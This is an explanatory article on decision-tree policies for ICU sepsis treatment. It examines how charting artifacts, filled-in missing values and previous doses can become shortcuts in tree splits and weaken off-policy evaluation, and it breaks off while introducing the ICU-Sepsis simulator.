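# Charting artifacts and past treatment as shortcuts in decision-tree policies for intensive care

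## What is a treatment tree, and what are its features made of?

A decision tree is a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one variable, or feature, with a cut-off. The answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, an end point that holds the model's output. In a policy tree, the leaves recommend treatments. Researchers grow such trees from the electronic records of intensive care units, mostly for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can end in organ failure. Besides antibiotics, the main treatments are intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and clinicians have not agreed on how to dose either for an individual patient. Trees are appealing because doctors can read them. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *POETREE* that many clinical guidelines already have this form.

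*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, an analysis of patients whose blood pressure had collapsed, gives a small example of a tree with two levels. The tree first tests whether the patient's peak vasopressor dose over the previous six hours was at most 0.16 micrograms per kilogram per minute, in equivalents of norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor. If it was, patients aged 60 or under stay on norepinephrine alone, and older patients also get epinephrine. If the dose was higher, patients with a mean arterial pressure of 57 mmHg or less get added vasopressin, and the rest get added epinephrine.

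Age and blood pressure describe the patient, but the dose at the top of the tree describes treatment the staff had already given. The analysis treats that dose as a measure of severity, and it may well be one. A tree can just as easily split on how often a nurse took a reading or whether a laboratory value exists. How such features get into a tree depends first on how the records are turned into training data.

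### From bedside entries to training data

Most of the sepsis work uses MIMIC, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers more than 60,000 admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The entries are irregular in time. Vital signs are recorded often, lactate (a marker of tissues short of oxygen) is recorded only if someone ordered the test, and drug rates change whenever a nurse or doctor adjusts them.

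Most learning algorithms expect regular steps, so researchers cut each stay into time windows. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, follow each patient from up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to up to 52 hours after it, which makes at most twenty windows of four hours. The four-hour width is a convention that goes back to the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that learned fluid and vasopressor dosing from MIMIC-III. Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used four-hour windows. Regular windows are also common well beyond sepsis research. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had resampled their data in time and only three had tested their models in a prospective human trial.

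Each window needs one number per variable. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025), a benchmark built from 35,239 patients in the newer MIMIC-IV, uses the mean when a window has several readings. When a window has none, it carries the last value forward for as long as that kind of value stays plausible (carry-forward imputation). It fills the remaining gaps by interpolation or from similar patients, and drops any variable with more than 80% of its values missing. The completed table doesn't show whether a lactate value was measured ten minutes ago or carried forward from this morning.

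The row of numbers for one window is the state. The treatment is the action, and nearly everyone codes it as a five-by-five grid: five levels of fluid volume times five levels of peak vasopressor dose, 25 actions in all. With the cut-offs that Sun and Tang use, a four-hour window gives these levels:

| Level | Fluid in four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
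| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

Sun and Tang pair the state from one window with the action from the next. If both came from the same window, the state could already reflect the effect of the drug, when it should describe the patient before the drug is given.

The last part is the reward, the number the policy should maximize, which is usually based on survival. Sun and Tang give 100 points for a survivor and 0 otherwise. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, give plus or minus 15 points at the end of the stay and small amounts during it for changes in lactate and in SOFA, an organ failure score.

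### Three routes to a tree

The simplest way to build a treatment tree is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the clinician's action from the patient's state. The treatment pattern it imitates is called the behaviour policy. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, fitted trees in this way to data from 11,482 sepsis patients. Each leaf groups patients whom clinicians treated alike, and the policy recommends the most common treatment in that leaf. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect ranking, their plain tree scored 86.9 at predicting clinicians' choices, against 88.1 for a neural network that had access to the full history. However, the fitting doesn't use survival, and the policy is as good as the most common treatment in each leaf.

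Offline reinforcement learning aims at the outcome instead. It looks for the policy that would have earned the highest long-run reward, using past records only. To get a tree this way, as *Non-greedy Tree-based Learning for Estimating Global Optimal Dynamic Treatment Decision Rules* (2023) explains, one can estimate the best treatment for each patient and then fit a tree to those estimates, or search among trees directly for the one that performs best. A widely used search of the direct kind, by Athey and Wager, runs through every possible tree of a small depth. *Exploring the heterogeneous impacts of Indonesia's conditional cash transfer scheme*, which applies it to a welfare programme, gives the quantity to maximise when the choice is simply to treat or not:

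$$\hat{A}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(2\pi(X_i) - 1\right)\hat{\Gamma}_i$$

Here $\pi(X_i)$ is 1 if the tree treats person *i* and 0 if it does not, and $\hat{\Gamma}_i$ is an estimate of how much treatment would help that person. A tree gains by treating people whom treatment helps and leaving out those whom it harms. The result depends on the estimates $\hat{\Gamma}_i$, which come from observational records.

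The septic-shock tree above came from a search on such estimates, for a single decision. Its estimated mortality was 27.87% when scored on the same patients used to build it, but 37.89% under cross-fitting, which scores patients with a model fitted to others. The estimate for the clinicians' own choices was 47.31%. Using one fixed strategy for every patient gave 37.01%, so the tree's splits did not improve on a uniform rule. For several decisions in a row, *Individualized fluid administration for critically ill patients with sepsis* (Zhang, Zheng and Liu, 2020) used backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works back to the first, to learn fluid rules from the records of 208 hospitals.

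Distillation, the remaining route, starts from a neural network that already works as a policy. The network labels each state with the action it prefers, and a tree learns to reproduce the labels. Lan, Yu and Charles, in *From Black Box to Bedside* (2025), did this for sepsis on MIMIC-III, starting with deep Q-networks, which estimate the long-run reward of each action in each state. The baseline network's agreement rate with clinicians was 0.231. Adding behaviour cloning, which penalised the network for departing from the recorded action, raised agreement to 0.906 without lowering the policy's estimated value. They then distilled the learned policies into shallow trees with a fidelity of at least 0.998.

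The 0.906 is the neural network's agreement with clinicians, and the 0.998 is the trees' fidelity to that network. Fidelity is ordinarily the share of states in which a tree and the network it imitates choose the same action, so it measures only how closely the tree copies the network. If the network withholds fluid whenever a patient has no recent lactate measurement, a tree with fidelity of 0.998 does the same in practically every such case. The agreement of 0.906 likewise measures how closely the network copies the clinicians, and the network picks up their habits along with whatever in the records happens to predict them.

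### How a variable wins a place in the tree

A tree that learns to predict actions grows from the top. At each node the algorithm tries every variable and every cut-off, and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups most uniform in their treatment. The usual yardstick is Gini impurity, the default in scikit-learn, the programming library that Matsson and colleagues used. For a group *S* in which a share $p_k$ of the windows received action *k*,

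$$G(S) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

The value is 0 when every window received the same action and rises as the actions become more mixed. A split of *n* windows into a left group of $n_L$ and a right group of $n_R$ scores the reduction

$$\Delta G = G(S) - \frac{n_L}{n}G(S_L) - \frac{n_R}{n}G(S_R)$$

In an invented example, a vasopressor was running in 150 of 1,000 windows, so the impurity is 1 − 0.85² − 0.15² = 0.255. Mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg in 200 windows, and a vasopressor was running in 80 of those and in 70 of the other 800. Splitting on that threshold reduces impurity by about 0.031. Staff drew a lactate in 250 windows, and a vasopressor was running in 105 of those and in 45 of the other 750. Splitting on whether staff drew a lactate reduces impurity by about 0.049, so that split goes at the top of the tree.

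The arithmetic is correct, but the formula contains only counts of actions on either side of a cut, so it cannot distinguish a reason for giving the drug from a by-product of the worry that led to it. This matters more in small trees. Matsson and colleagues allowed between two and nine levels and required each leaf to hold at least 1% of the samples. Under such limits, a variable that scores slightly lower than another may not appear at all, which is one reason why reading a tree has limits as a check. Among other kinds of tree, a value search uses the estimated benefit above, and POETREE gradually adjusts its splits to fit the recorded actions, but neither score accounts for where a feature came from.

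### What the features are made of

A reader expects a treatment tree to use physiological variables such as heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, creatinine (a sign of kidney function), lactate, and blood acidity. A clinician can usually say why a high or low value of one of these should change the treatment.

Charting features, such as the number of blood pressure readings in a window, the hours since the last lactate, or a flag for a missing value, describe the documentation. They can be useful because whether a value exists carries information about the patient or the clinician's judgement, which is called informative missingness. The states in the studies by Raghu and colleagues, by Sun and Tang, and by Matsson and colleagues contain no such counts or flags, but charting can still affect these states through the way missing values are filled in. In *How Should We Represent History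 in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) filled gaps in three of their four datasets mainly with the patient's last valid value and, failing that, with an average or the most frequent category. When gaps are filled with an average, every patient who never had a given test has the same number for it, and a tree can isolate those patients with one split just below that number and one just above.

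Treatment-derived features record past or current treatment, or have a value that treatment has changed. The simplest are previous doses, which researchers deliberately include in the state. The 20 variables that Matsson and colleagues used for sepsis in 2025 include the fluid and vasopressor doses of the preceding four hours, and their 2024 comparison found that interpretable models with hand-made summaries did substantially worse when they ignored history entirely. Huang and colleagues measured how much such variables improve predictions in models other than trees. Adding treatment variables raised a recurrent neural network's score for predicting who would need vasopressors from 0.779 to 0.911, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was much smaller for predicting death in hospital, from 0.825 to 0.838, though they suspect that the six-hour observation period for this task was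 too short for treatment effects to appear.

Other treatment-derived features are harder to spot. Raghu and colleagues list mechanical ventilation and FiO2 as physiological features, yet FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas a patient breathes, and staff set it for ventilated patients. The SOFA score's cardiovascular points depend partly on vasopressor doses. Blood pressure is also partly treatment-derived when a vasopressor is maintaining it.

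### Four terms for what can go wrong

A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because it predicted well in the records, though that relation may not hold when the model gives advice. For example, a recent lactate test predicts that a patient will get a vasopressor if doctors order the test when they are worried, but a split on recent testing is uninformative in a unit that tests everyone every six hours. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on where and how the tree will be used, and a physiological variable can also be a shortcut.

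Confounding by indication is bias that arises because sicker patients are more likely to be treated. Huang and colleagues found higher mortality among patients who received vasopressors or antibiotics than among those who did not, and attributed the difference to this bias. Statistical adjustment can correct for severity only as far as the records capture it, and some reasons for treatment decisions are never recorded. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives the example of vasopressors that clinicians withdraw because a dying patient is moving to comfort care. The records don't label that decision, so the falling dose can look like that of a recovering patient.

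Leakage means training on information that would not be available when the decision is made. One source is the time window that state and action share. A less obvious source may be the Elixhauser index of chronic illness, which appears in the states used by Raghu and by Matsson and colleagues. Researchers commonly compute it from billing codes, which hospitals assign after the stay is over.

Off-policy evaluation estimates from past records how a new policy would have done. The common method, weighted importance sampling, reweights the patients whose recorded treatment happened to resemble the new policy's advice:

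$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\mu$ the estimated behaviour policy, $a_t$ and $s_t$ the recorded action and state in window *t*, and $G_i$ the total reward of patient *i*. When the two policies differ a lot, a few patients get nearly all the weight. In the 2025 sepsis experiment by Matsson and colleagues, a policy that picked doses at random had an average estimated value of 97.9, against 71.6 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 if everyone dies to 100 if everyone lives. The effective sample size for that estimate was 1.6 patients out of 2,297. Their policy of giving the most common treatment scored a more believable 74.1, with an effective sample size of 64.

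The other weakness, which a larger sample would not remove, is that the test patients usually come from the same hospital as the training patients, under the same charting habits. A shortcut that works in the training records therefore tends to work in the test records too.

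## Why would a tree split on whether a test was done?

Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2019), in *Missingness as Stability*, describe two causes of informative missingness.

One reason is the time window. Suppose staff test an unstable patient's creatinine every six hours and a stable patient's once a day. In four-hour windows, the unstable patient has a value in four windows out of six and the stable patient in one out of six. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, a window with a creatinine value comes from an unstable patient four times out of five, whatever the value is. The strength of this signal depends on the window width the researcher chose. With eight-hour windows the odds fall from 4:1 to 3:1, and with full-day windows every patient has a value, so the signal disappears.

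The other cause is that intensive-care doctors often order an erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation, when they suspect infection or inflammation. If the test is absent, they may not have suspected either. The suspicion can rest on things nobody wrote down, such as how the patient looked or what a nurse said at handover, and then the order is the only trace of it in the data.

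Staff also stop testing for reasons other than a patient being stable. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) distinguish the wish to order a test from the events that prevent it, including death, discharge and a move to comfort care. A group of time windows without a lactate test can therefore contain both recovering and dying patients, and a tree that splits on whether lactate was measured gives both the same advice.

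### Orders, timing and survival

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018, *Biases in electronic health record data*) checked whether having had a laboratory test, regardless of its result, predicted survival three years later. They studied 272 common tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had the test predicted survival for 233 of them (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and blood gases had some of the highest odds. For the other 22, including cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, patients who had the test were less likely to die, presumably because doctors tend to order these tests at routine check-ups.

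They then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. One model used the value and any flag for an abnormally high or low result. The other used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind, if there was one. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of these tests, or 68%.

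For example, doctors rarely repeat a white blood cell count within a day, or order one in the middle of the night, unless they think the patient is sick. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, lower than that of patients whose count at 4 pm was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Of the patients with a normal count less than a day after a previous test, 78.9% survived.

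Some of the tests in this comparison are widely used in sepsis research. For creatinine, platelets, bilirubin and white cells, the timing of the test predicted survival better than the result did. For lactate, and for oxygen and carbon dioxide in arterial blood, the result was the better predictor. For most of the 174 tests, including lactate, the best model used both timing and result.

These figures do not apply directly to intensive care. The cohort included outpatients, and part of the 4 am effect arises because most people who have blood drawn at that hour are already in hospital. All intensive care patients are in hospital, and a review of hospital data and daily rhythms by Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) notes that hospital laboratories typically receive routine samples in the early morning. A 5 am blood count in intensive care may therefore reflect only this routine, whereas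 a count at 2 pm may have been ordered because somebody was worried about the patient.

The outcome was also survival, whereas a tree built by behaviour cloning predicts treatment. *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions* (Valko and Hauskrecht, 2026) examined doctors' decisions, covering 335 kinds of laboratory order and 407 kinds of medication decision in 4,486 patients who had had heart surgery. Many of these decisions were easy to predict from a single simple pattern, such as the last value of one test, the time since a certain test was ordered, or the time since a procedure. A tree that imitates doctors can therefore split on a charting feature instead of a physiological one.

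### Testing the idea on heparin

Fleming and colleagues looked for the signal in a treatment problem, using the records of 8,983 intensive-care patients who received unfractionated heparin, a drug against blood clots, between 2012 and 2018. Too much heparin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so doctors adjust the dose to keep a clotting time, the aPTT, within a target range, usually 40 to 80 seconds.

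Each observation in the data is a moment when doctors ordered the two standard heparin tests together. For each one, the researchers noted which other laboratory tests were missing and measured how much the aPTT changed between the observation before and the one after. The median change was 27.10 when the prothrombin time, another clotting test, was missing and 35.44 when it was present. Five other tests showed the same pattern after correction for multiple comparisons. Three of them check the liver, and the gap was smaller for these (for bilirubin, 32.71 when missing and 36.21 when present). Liver trouble can affect both the aPTT and how the body handles heparin, so a doctor who orders a bilirubin test may have seen a reason to expect instability.

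They then asked whether a policy does better if it knows what was missing. They gave the state a yes-or-no flag for every variable with gaps and learned a dosing policy by offline reinforcement learning. The learner used a large collection of randomised trees to estimate long-run reward, so the result was not a policy tree that anyone could read. The reward subtracted a point for every observation, to penalise a longer stay, and another when the aPTT was out of range. Four versions of importance sampling, the reweighting method used for off-policy evaluation, gave these estimates, where a number closer to zero is better:

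| Estimator | No flags | Flags in policy and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.547 | −0.504 |
| Weighted | −2.159 | −2.049 |
| Stepwise | −1.137 | −1.046 |
| Stepwise weighted | −3.843 | −3.710 |

All four estimates improve, but each improvement is smaller than one standard deviation across the five validation folds, and Fleming and colleagues report that none is significant. The four estimators also use the same patients, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be. More importantly, their estimates of the same policy's value range from −0.5 to −3.8, which is too uncertain to establish a difference of 0.1. The study provides good evidence that gaps indicate steadier patients, but weak evidence that a policy should use the gaps.

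Later work has strengthened the first finding more than the second. In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) found that MIMIC-IV patients whom staff monitored more intensively were more likely to die in hospital. They add that clinical notes depend on staff habits even more than laboratory tests do.

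Their sepsis policy is a neural network whose inputs include the time since each variable was last recorded, running counts of observations, missing rates and recent measurement frequency. With survival scored as +1 and death as −1, its estimated value on MIMIC-III was 0.679, against 0.528 for clinicians. On MIMIC-IV the figures were 0.634 and 0.521. On eICU, a database from many American hospitals, they were 0.604 and 0.534, a margin less than half as large as on MIMIC-III. The system also uses clinical notes and keeps a running estimate of the patient's hidden condition, so these margins do not show how much the charting features contributed.

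### When the test beats its own result

In the earlier invented example, a lactate order beat low blood pressure to the top of the tree. A second constructed example shows that the order can also beat the lactate result. Imagine another 1,000 four-hour windows. Staff measured lactate in 300 of them, and half of those values were above 2 mmol/L, a common cut-off for a raised lactate. A vasopressor was running in 185 windows, as follows:

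| Lactate in the window | Windows | With vasopressor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, above 2 | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Measured, 2 or below | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Not measured | 700 | 35 | 5% |

The Gini impurity of all 1,000 windows is 1 − 0.185² − 0.815² = 0.302. If the tree splits on whether staff measured lactate, one branch has 300 windows with an impurity of 0.5 and the other has 700 with an impurity of 0.095. The reduction is

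$$0.302 - 0.3 \times 0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.095 = 0.085$$

If the tree splits on whether lactate was above 2, and untested windows count as not above 2, one branch has 150 windows with an impurity of 0.48. The other has 850 windows, 95 of them with the drug, and an impurity of 0.199. The reduction is

$$0.302 - 0.15 \times 0.48 - 0.85 \times 0.199 = 0.061$$

The tree splits on whether a test was done because doctors who tested were much more likely to give the drug, even when the result was normal. They gave it in 40% of windows with a normal result (middle row of the table), eight times as often as when they had not tested.

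Once the tree has split on testing, the lactate value adds little. Splitting the 300 tested windows at a lactate of 2 reduces the overall impurity by only another 0.006, so a tree with a tight size limit may leave the value out. Its leaf for tested patients would then contain equal numbers of windows with and without a vasopressor. With one more treated window, the tree would recommend a vasopressor for every patient whose lactate had been tested, even if the result was normal. That would be a poor rule for treating patients, though a split on testing is not always a mistake.

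Shahin and colleagues prove that when the decision to test depends on the level of the substance itself, no analysis of the same records can separate the influence of the level from that of the decision to test. Their proof concerns outcomes, but the table above shows the same difficulty with treatment. Nobody knows what lactate was in the 700 untested windows. Perhaps it was raised in just 35 of them, the same 35 in which doctors gave the drug because of what they saw at the bedside. The drug would then have been running in 68% of all windows with raised lactate and in 7% of the others. Or perhaps lactate was raised in 300 of the 700, and doctors gave the drug in 5% of the untested windows whether or not it was raised. The shares would then be 23% and 15%. Lactate is closely tied to treatment in the first case and only loosely in the second, but both produce the same records. More patients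 from the same hospital would not help. Testing every patient would, because the decision to test would no longer determine which values are recorded.

### How filling the gaps hides the signal

Many sepsis datasets have no column for "lactate measured", but the usual ways of filling gaps can stand in for one.

The crudest cause is a numeric code for missing results. Shahin and colleagues give the example of four patients, two with lactates of 4.2 and 1.1 and two who were never tested, coded as −1. Any cut between −1 and 1.1 separates the tested patients from the untested ones. If the tree cuts halfway, the split reads "lactate ≤ 0.05". A clinician would probably notice this, since patients do not have lactates that low.

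A median is harder to spot. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) is a recent example of a study that carries the last value forward and uses the median of the variable wherever there is no earlier value. Consider the median by itself first. In the constructed example, half of the 300 measured values lie above 2 and half at or below it. If no reading was exactly 2.0 and the nearest ones were 1.9 and 2.1, the median is 2.0, and all 700 untested windows receive that number. The tree can now cut at 2.05 and then at 1.95:

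- Lactate above 2.05: a vasopressor in 60% of windows
- Lactate between 1.95 and 2.05: a vasopressor in 5%
- Lactate of 1.95 or less: a vasopressor in 40%

These are the three rows of the earlier table. The two cuts together reduce impurity by 0.091, exactly as much as a split on testing followed by a split on the value. The tree appears to use only lactate, and it seems to have learned a pattern that makes no medical sense, because patients with a low lactate get the drug far more often than patients with a middling one. A reader who saw both cuts might suspect a filled value. Pruning the tree to the cut at 2.05 would remove the oddity but leave the 700 untested windows in the "low lactate" branch. Standardising the variable, as that sepsis study does, doesn't help either, because it moves the spike to another number and leaves every untested window on it.

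Carrying the last value forward limits the spike at the median to windows before the patient's first lactate, so a cut around it isolates patients who have not been tested yet. Every later gap contains an earlier result. Suppose a patient's lactate is 4.0 at 6 am and 1.6 at the next test, at 8 pm. The state contains 4.0 for the three windows in between. Doctors may have waited fourteen hours because the patient was plainly getting better, but a tree that gives vasopressors when lactate is above 2 would recommend one in all three windows.

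Stale values also weaken the physiological split during training. Suppose carrying old lactate values forward puts a value above 2 into 200 of the 700 untested windows, and a vasopressor was running in 10 of those. The group above 2 grows from 150 windows to 350, and the share with the drug falls from 60% to 29%. The impurity reduction from splitting at 2 drops from 0.061 to 0.011. The lactate value now looks nearly useless, although the biology has not changed, and any feature that still tracks testing becomes a better split by comparison. Including the change in lactate since the previous window in the state can easily create such a feature by accident, because a change of exactly zero nearly always means that nobody repeated the test.

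Fleming and colleagues criticise this practice in particular. In their reading of the literature, most researchers who carried values forward kept no note of which ones were filled in. Liang and colleagues use a fill that takes age into account. The last reading $y'$ drifts towards the average $\mu$ as time passes:

$$\hat{y} = \xi\, y' + (1 - \xi)\,\mu$$

Here $\xi$ is close to 1 soon after a test and shrinks as time passes. With a last lactate of 4.0, an average of 2.0 and $\xi = 0.5$, the filled value is 3.0. That is more cautious than repeating 4.0, but it mixes the patient's lactate with the time since the test. Their network receives the time as a separate input, so it can account for it. A tree that received only the 3.0 would treat it the same as a fresh reading of 3.0.

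### Leaving out patients with gaps

Pace and colleagues avoided filled-in values in their intensive-care experiment with POETREE. The tree uses temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, white cell count, haematocrit, haemoglobin, creatinine and potassium to predict whether doctors prescribe antibiotics. They removed every MIMIC-III patient who had a missing value in any of these eight variables or whose measurements were not consecutive, which left 4,222 patients with up to six time steps each. Because no values are missing, a tree grown on these data cannot split on missingness, either directly or by isolating a filled-in value.

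But excluding patients with incomplete measurements works like a split made before the tree is grown, with one branch thrown away. The tree then describes how doctors prescribe antibiotics for fully charted patients, and the finished diagram doesn't show that condition. It has no branch for a new patient without a potassium result. The user has to order the test or guess a value, and guessing brings back the problem that the exclusion was meant to remove.

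Patients kept by such a rule are probably sicker than the rest. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 people who had an anaesthetic, using the anaesthetist's rating of their health. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis and procedure, among other things, those with severe disease that constantly threatened their lives had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results in the previous year as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. Most of these people were not in intensive care, where everyone is monitored more closely, so the ratios among MIMIC patients could well be smaller.

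Requiring complete records over time can remove even more patients. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025), about 72% of a MIMIC-III sepsis cohort did not have a complete record of the 48 hours after onset. Very few of these patients had died in that time, and most had left intensive care early. Analyzing only complete records would have kept the 28% who stayed and excluded most of the patients who got better quickly. POETREE's rule allowed short stays, but it also makes the tree's population depend on how care unfolded.

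A milder exclusion rule leaves more filled-in values in the data. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, not a tree, to predict complications of cancer from routine blood tests. They excluded only patients who had a quarter or fewer of the expected values, which removed 279 of 4,184 people. In the remaining data, staff had measured 43.1% of the entries, and a separate model filled in the rest. The measured share ranged from 86% for creatinine to about 12% for some detailed blood counts, so readers can't tell from a variable's name whether its values are mostly measurements or mostly guesses.

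Pace and colleagues handled gaps differently in their second real dataset, which follows people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. There the tree predicts whether a doctor will order a brain scan, and one of its inputs is the scan result from the previous visit. This can be a below-average, average or above-average volume of the hippocampus (a brain region that shrinks in the disease), or "no MRI scan". Because a missing scan has its own category, a reader can see whether the tree splits on it.

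## Why do trees split on the treatment already given?

A vasopressor dose reflects clinicians' concern more directly than a lactate order does, because it records their last treatment decision. Nurses give the drug as a continuous infusion, which runs at the same rate until somebody changes it. The rate changes little in most four-hour windows, so the last recorded dose predicts the next one well. As a result, a tree can split on past treatment before it splits on any vital sign.

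Take another 1,000 invented windows with a vasopressor running in 185 of them, as in the lactate example. Suppose the drug had been running in the window before in 180 cases. Staff kept it going in 160 of these, and started it in 25 of the other 820:

| Vasopressor in the previous window | Windows | With vasopressor now | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 180 | 160 | 89% |
| Not running | 820 | 25 | 3% |

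Splitting on the treatment given in the previous window reduces Gini impurity by 0.218. In the earlier example, splitting on whether staff had measured lactate reduced it by 0.085, and splitting on the lactate value reduced it by 0.061. Past treatment gives by far the largest reduction of the three, so the tree splits on it.

After the split on earlier treatment, physiological variables can reduce only the impurity that remains. Suppose mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg in 100 of the 820 windows without earlier treatment, and 20 of the 25 vasopressor starts happened in those 100. Staff then started the drug in 20% of the low-pressure windows and 0.7% of the others, but splitting on pressure reduces overall impurity by only 0.007, so a tree with a tight size limit may well leave that split out. Even if the tree includes it, 80 of the 100 low-pressure windows have no vasopressor, so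 a policy that recommends the most common treatment in each leaf advises against the drug on both sides of the split. The tree never recommends starting it unless a deeper split isolates a group in which staff started the drug more than half the time.

With shorter time windows, copying the last dose is also correct more often. If a patient's infusion rate changes once every twelve hours, one in three four-hour windows contains a change, but only one in twelve one-hour windows does. Shorter windows may still be worth using, since Sun and Tang found that policies learned with one-hour and two-hour windows did best overall, although the effect of window width varied with how they set up the learning.

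### Two doses against eighteen measurements

Matsson and colleagues measured the effect of persistence in their 2024 comparison of ways to represent a patient's history. Their sepsis data covered 20,932 MIMIC-III patients, followed for up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with a median of 13 steps per patient. Each model predicted which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses the clinicians chose next. Some models received only the current observations, which were 18 variables such as heart rate, blood pressure, lactate and SOFA. Others received only the previous action, recorded as the actual fluid and vasopressor doses of the preceding four hours. A third group received both.

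The score was the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a single treatment, it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen window in which clinicians gave the treatment than to a randomly chosen window in which they did not. As before, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With more than two possible actions, the figure is an average over comparisons between them. The decision trees scored as follows on the sepsis data and on three other medical datasets:

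| Input to the tree | Sepsis | Chronic lung disease in intensive care | Rheumatoid arthritis | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observations | 78.2 | 74.7 | 58.8 | 53.9 |
| Previous action | 90.6 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 53.8 |
| Both | 92.1 | 96.0 | 95.7 | 54.3 |

In sepsis, two doses already given predicted the clinicians' next choice much better than 18 measurements did. Adding the measurements to a tree that had the doses raised the score by 1.5 points, while adding the doses to a tree that had the measurements raised it by 13.9. Even the score of 78.2 from the measurements alone partly reflects past treatment, because the measurements include SOFA, which depends in part on vasopressor doses.

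The Alzheimer's column supports persistence as the explanation. Whether to order a brain scan is a separate choice at each visit, and the previous choice predicted the next one hardly better than guessing. In arthritis, patients often stay on the same drug for years, and the previous drug predicted the next one almost perfectly.

Models other than trees also did better with the previous doses. On sepsis, logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, scored 82.1 with observations and 88.0 with previous doses, and a neural network went from 84.1 to 91.1. The tree gained 12.4 points, about twice as much as either, probably because a few splits on one dose capture persistence in dosing, whereas a tree needs many splits to combine 18 measurements. A tree grown by the POETREE method, which receives the whole history and has to learn what to carry forward, scored 77.0 on sepsis, lower than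 the tree given the last doses directly.

### Early windows and fast-changing patients

Matsson and colleagues were suspicious of how well the previous action predicted treatment, since doctors surely base their choices on more than the last one, so they broke the sepsis results down by stage of treatment. Trees given only the previous action predicted clinicians' decisions poorly in the early windows but well later in the stay, perhaps because patients had stabilised and clinicians kept repeating the same treatment.

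Part of the early failure is unavoidable. The first window has no previous action, so the researchers entered a previous dose of zero for everyone. A tree that uses only this input must therefore make the same prediction for every patient, whether their blood pressure is normal or collapsing. Yet this is when clinicians have to decide whether to start treatment.

The other breakdown was by how fast patients changed. It used the average rate of change of NEWS2, a warning score that rises as vital signs get worse. The models in this comparison were logistic regressions, not trees. The table gives the percentage by which their AUROC fell short of that of a neural network with access to the full history:

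| Input | Improving fast | Nearly steady, improving | Nearly steady, worsening | Worsening fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observations | 12.5 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| Previous action | 10.5 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Both | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The previous action outperformed the observations by about 7 percentage points in the nearly steady patients, but by only 2 in those who improved fast. Models with both inputs had a similar shortfall in all four groups, so blood pressure, lactate and the other observations must contribute more when a patient is changing. The trees' average gain of 1.5 points hides this. The breakdown probably also understates the problem, because it sorts patients by their average change over the stay, and even a patient who deteriorates fast has many windows in which the infusion continues.

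Matsson and colleagues examined visits in the arthritis data where the treatment changed. A tree needed around 30 leaves and information on the current visit, the last treatment and the earlier history to come close to the best score at these visits. A tree with only the last treatment could not grow beyond five to ten leaves, since it had nothing else to split on.

### An optimal policy that leaned on the last fluid dose

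The trees above imitate clinicians, so they repeat the treatments that clinicians repeat. A policy trained for survival might depend more on the patient's condition. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examined one such policy, a neural network rather than a tree, with simulated patients.

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built the simulator in *ICU-Sepsis* from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They cut the records into four-hour blocks and grouped similar patient descriptions into 716 states, including a few that only mark the end of a stay. Each state has a typical profile of 47 features, including vital signs, laboratory values, severity scores, fluid balance and vasopressor dose. Given a state and one of 25 actions, the simulator picks the next state with the frequency seen in the records. Survival earns 1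 point and death earns 0, so the average return is a survival probability.

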